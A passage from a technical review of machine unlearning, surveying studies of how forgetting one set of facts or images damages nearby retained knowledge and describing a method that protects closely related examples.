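The pattern also appears in language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning changed a model's answers more on retained examples that were closer to the forget set in representation space. *RA²* (2026) reports that after unlearning, a model can do well on general tests and still be unreliable on harmless questions that mention something from the forgotten domain.

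In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how well distance predicts the damage. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately. With gradient ascent in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages from the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three unlearning methods they tested. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively, so by this measure the damage was only slightly greater on other passages from the same topic than on other topics.

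Su and colleagues then tried to predict, before any unlearning, how much each set of passages would be damaged relative to the forget set. For Llama, predictions based only on the positions of the two sets' average vectors had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the actual damage, depending on the unlearning method. Adding features such as passage length and vocabulary changed the range to 0.54 to 0.59. They also report correlations as high as 0.93 for the full set of features in a separate comparison, so it is unclear how much the added features improve the predictions.

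Overlap therefore seems to predict damage better in unlearning than in steering, where the rank correlations between cosine and side effects were only about 0.14 to 0.28. There are good reasons to expect this difference, although the two results are not strictly comparable, because the unlearning result uses perplexity on different topics and the steering result uses a judge's scores for different behaviours.

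Side effects are easier to predict for unlearning than for steering, for two reasons. First, steering can strengthen or weaken another behaviour, so a prediction has to get the sign right. Unlearning mostly makes a model worse, and in the linear case the harm is the same at a cosine of −0.6 as at 0.6. Second, passages about one topic differ clearly from passages about other topics, whereas many of the steered behaviours were closely related.

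How a method changes the model may also matter. A gradient step that changes a layer's output for one input also changes its output for another, in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs. This happens in every layer the method updates. Steering usually adds a vector at one layer, and the later layers determine its effect.

However, Su and colleagues measured distance with a separate text encoder, not with the activations of the models they edited, so their result shows that unlearning does more damage to similar text but not that overlap in the model is the cause. Unlearning might also damage related passages more because the model processes them with the same later layers, as the third view suggests.

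The damage also depends heavily on the unlearning method. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing knowledge related to biological weapons from Llama3-8B, using over 350,000 questions about topics at different distances from the target. All eight did the most damage near the target, but the damage faded with distance at different rates. For one method, ELM, the curve of damage against distance was nearly the same in four model families. Overlap may therefore help predict which knowledge will be damaged most, while the method largely determines how severe the damage is and how far it spreads.

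### Facts with many connections

The unlearning method can reverse the effect of entanglement on the forgotten knowledge itself. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026) studied facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models. They built a network linking people, places and other things mentioned together in the source texts. A prompt gets a higher entanglement score when it mentions more of these, especially ones close to the network's central figures.

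Before unlearning, the models answered higher-scoring prompts correctly more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). One unlearning method trained the models to replace the facts with generic text, which weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other used gradient ascent on the facts, with a penalty for changing the model's output on retained text. It reversed the correlation in all eight combinations of model and subject (−0.14 to −0.25). Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many other forgotten facts, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

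To test whether entanglement was the cause, they rewrote each prompt to change its score while still asking for the same fact. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | Replacement with generic text | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Higher entanglement score | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Lower entanglement score | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

These effects are large and in the predicted directions, but the rewriting may confound them. Raising a score meant adding names, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. The extra names could give the model hints after the first method and trigger the trained suppression after gradient ascent. The results for prompts that appealed to authority also don't fit the explanation well. These prompts had the highest average scores, yet after gradient ascent they recovered 5 to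 17 percentage points more facts than the original prompts.

The study measured connections within the forgotten domain, not overlap with retained knowledge. If Shah and colleagues' explanation is right, a retained fact with many links to forgotten ones should also be especially vulnerable to gradient ascent. They didn't test this prediction, but it would fit Dolgova and Stich's results.

### Protecting the closest knowledge

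*Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an unlearning method for cases where some retained examples closely resemble the forgotten ones. The first step raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on dissimilar retained examples constant. It leaves out the similar retained examples because protecting them would conflict directly with forgetting.

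To repair the close examples, the method then computes the weight change that would most reduce their loss and subtracts the parts that would affect the average loss on the forget set or on the distant examples. This is orthogonalisation applied to weight changes, and small steps leave both averages almost unchanged.

However, an average can stay the same while individual examples change. In their tests, the model began to recognise some of the forgotten images again, while its loss on others rose to compensate. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the forget set's losses before and after the repair and compare them in order:

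W₂² = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th smallest losses before and after. This is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, and it grows if some losses fall towards zero even when the average stays the same.

They tested the method on three image datasets and on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. A language model trained on wrong labels had learned to classify toxic statements about LGBTQ people as harmless. It had to unlearn this without changing how it classified harmless statements about the same people. The table gives accuracy on new examples before and after unlearning. Lower accuracy is better for the forgotten examples.

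| Task | Forgotten | Close retained | Distant retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish, keeping other fish | 90.0% → 2.3% | 80.0% → 78.2% | 85.3% → 81.1% |
| Dogs, keeping other mammals | 89.4% → 3.1% | 95.0% → 91.3% | 93.3% → 88.9% |
| Some faces in a class, keeping the rest | 81.4% → 25.5% | 89.9% → 75.1% | 90.8% → 92.4% |
| Toxic statements labelled harmless | 78.1% → 14.3% | 95.5% → 85.9% | 85.6% → 85.2% |

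Other methods often failed on the close examples. DELETE, which otherwise did well on the fish task, cut accuracy on the other fish to 2.8% but kept it at 82.1% on distant classes. This happened partly because the classifier only had to answer "fish", so the forgotten and retained fish had the same correct answer. Such a severe collapse may be less likely when the answers differ. The advantage was much smaller on ToxiGen, where an existing method, GDR, reached 19.8% on the forgotten statements and 83.9% on the close ones.

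The penalty on the distribution of losses lowered accuracy on the other fish from 87.0% to 78.2%, but it also cut recognition of the forgotten training images from 18.9% to zero.
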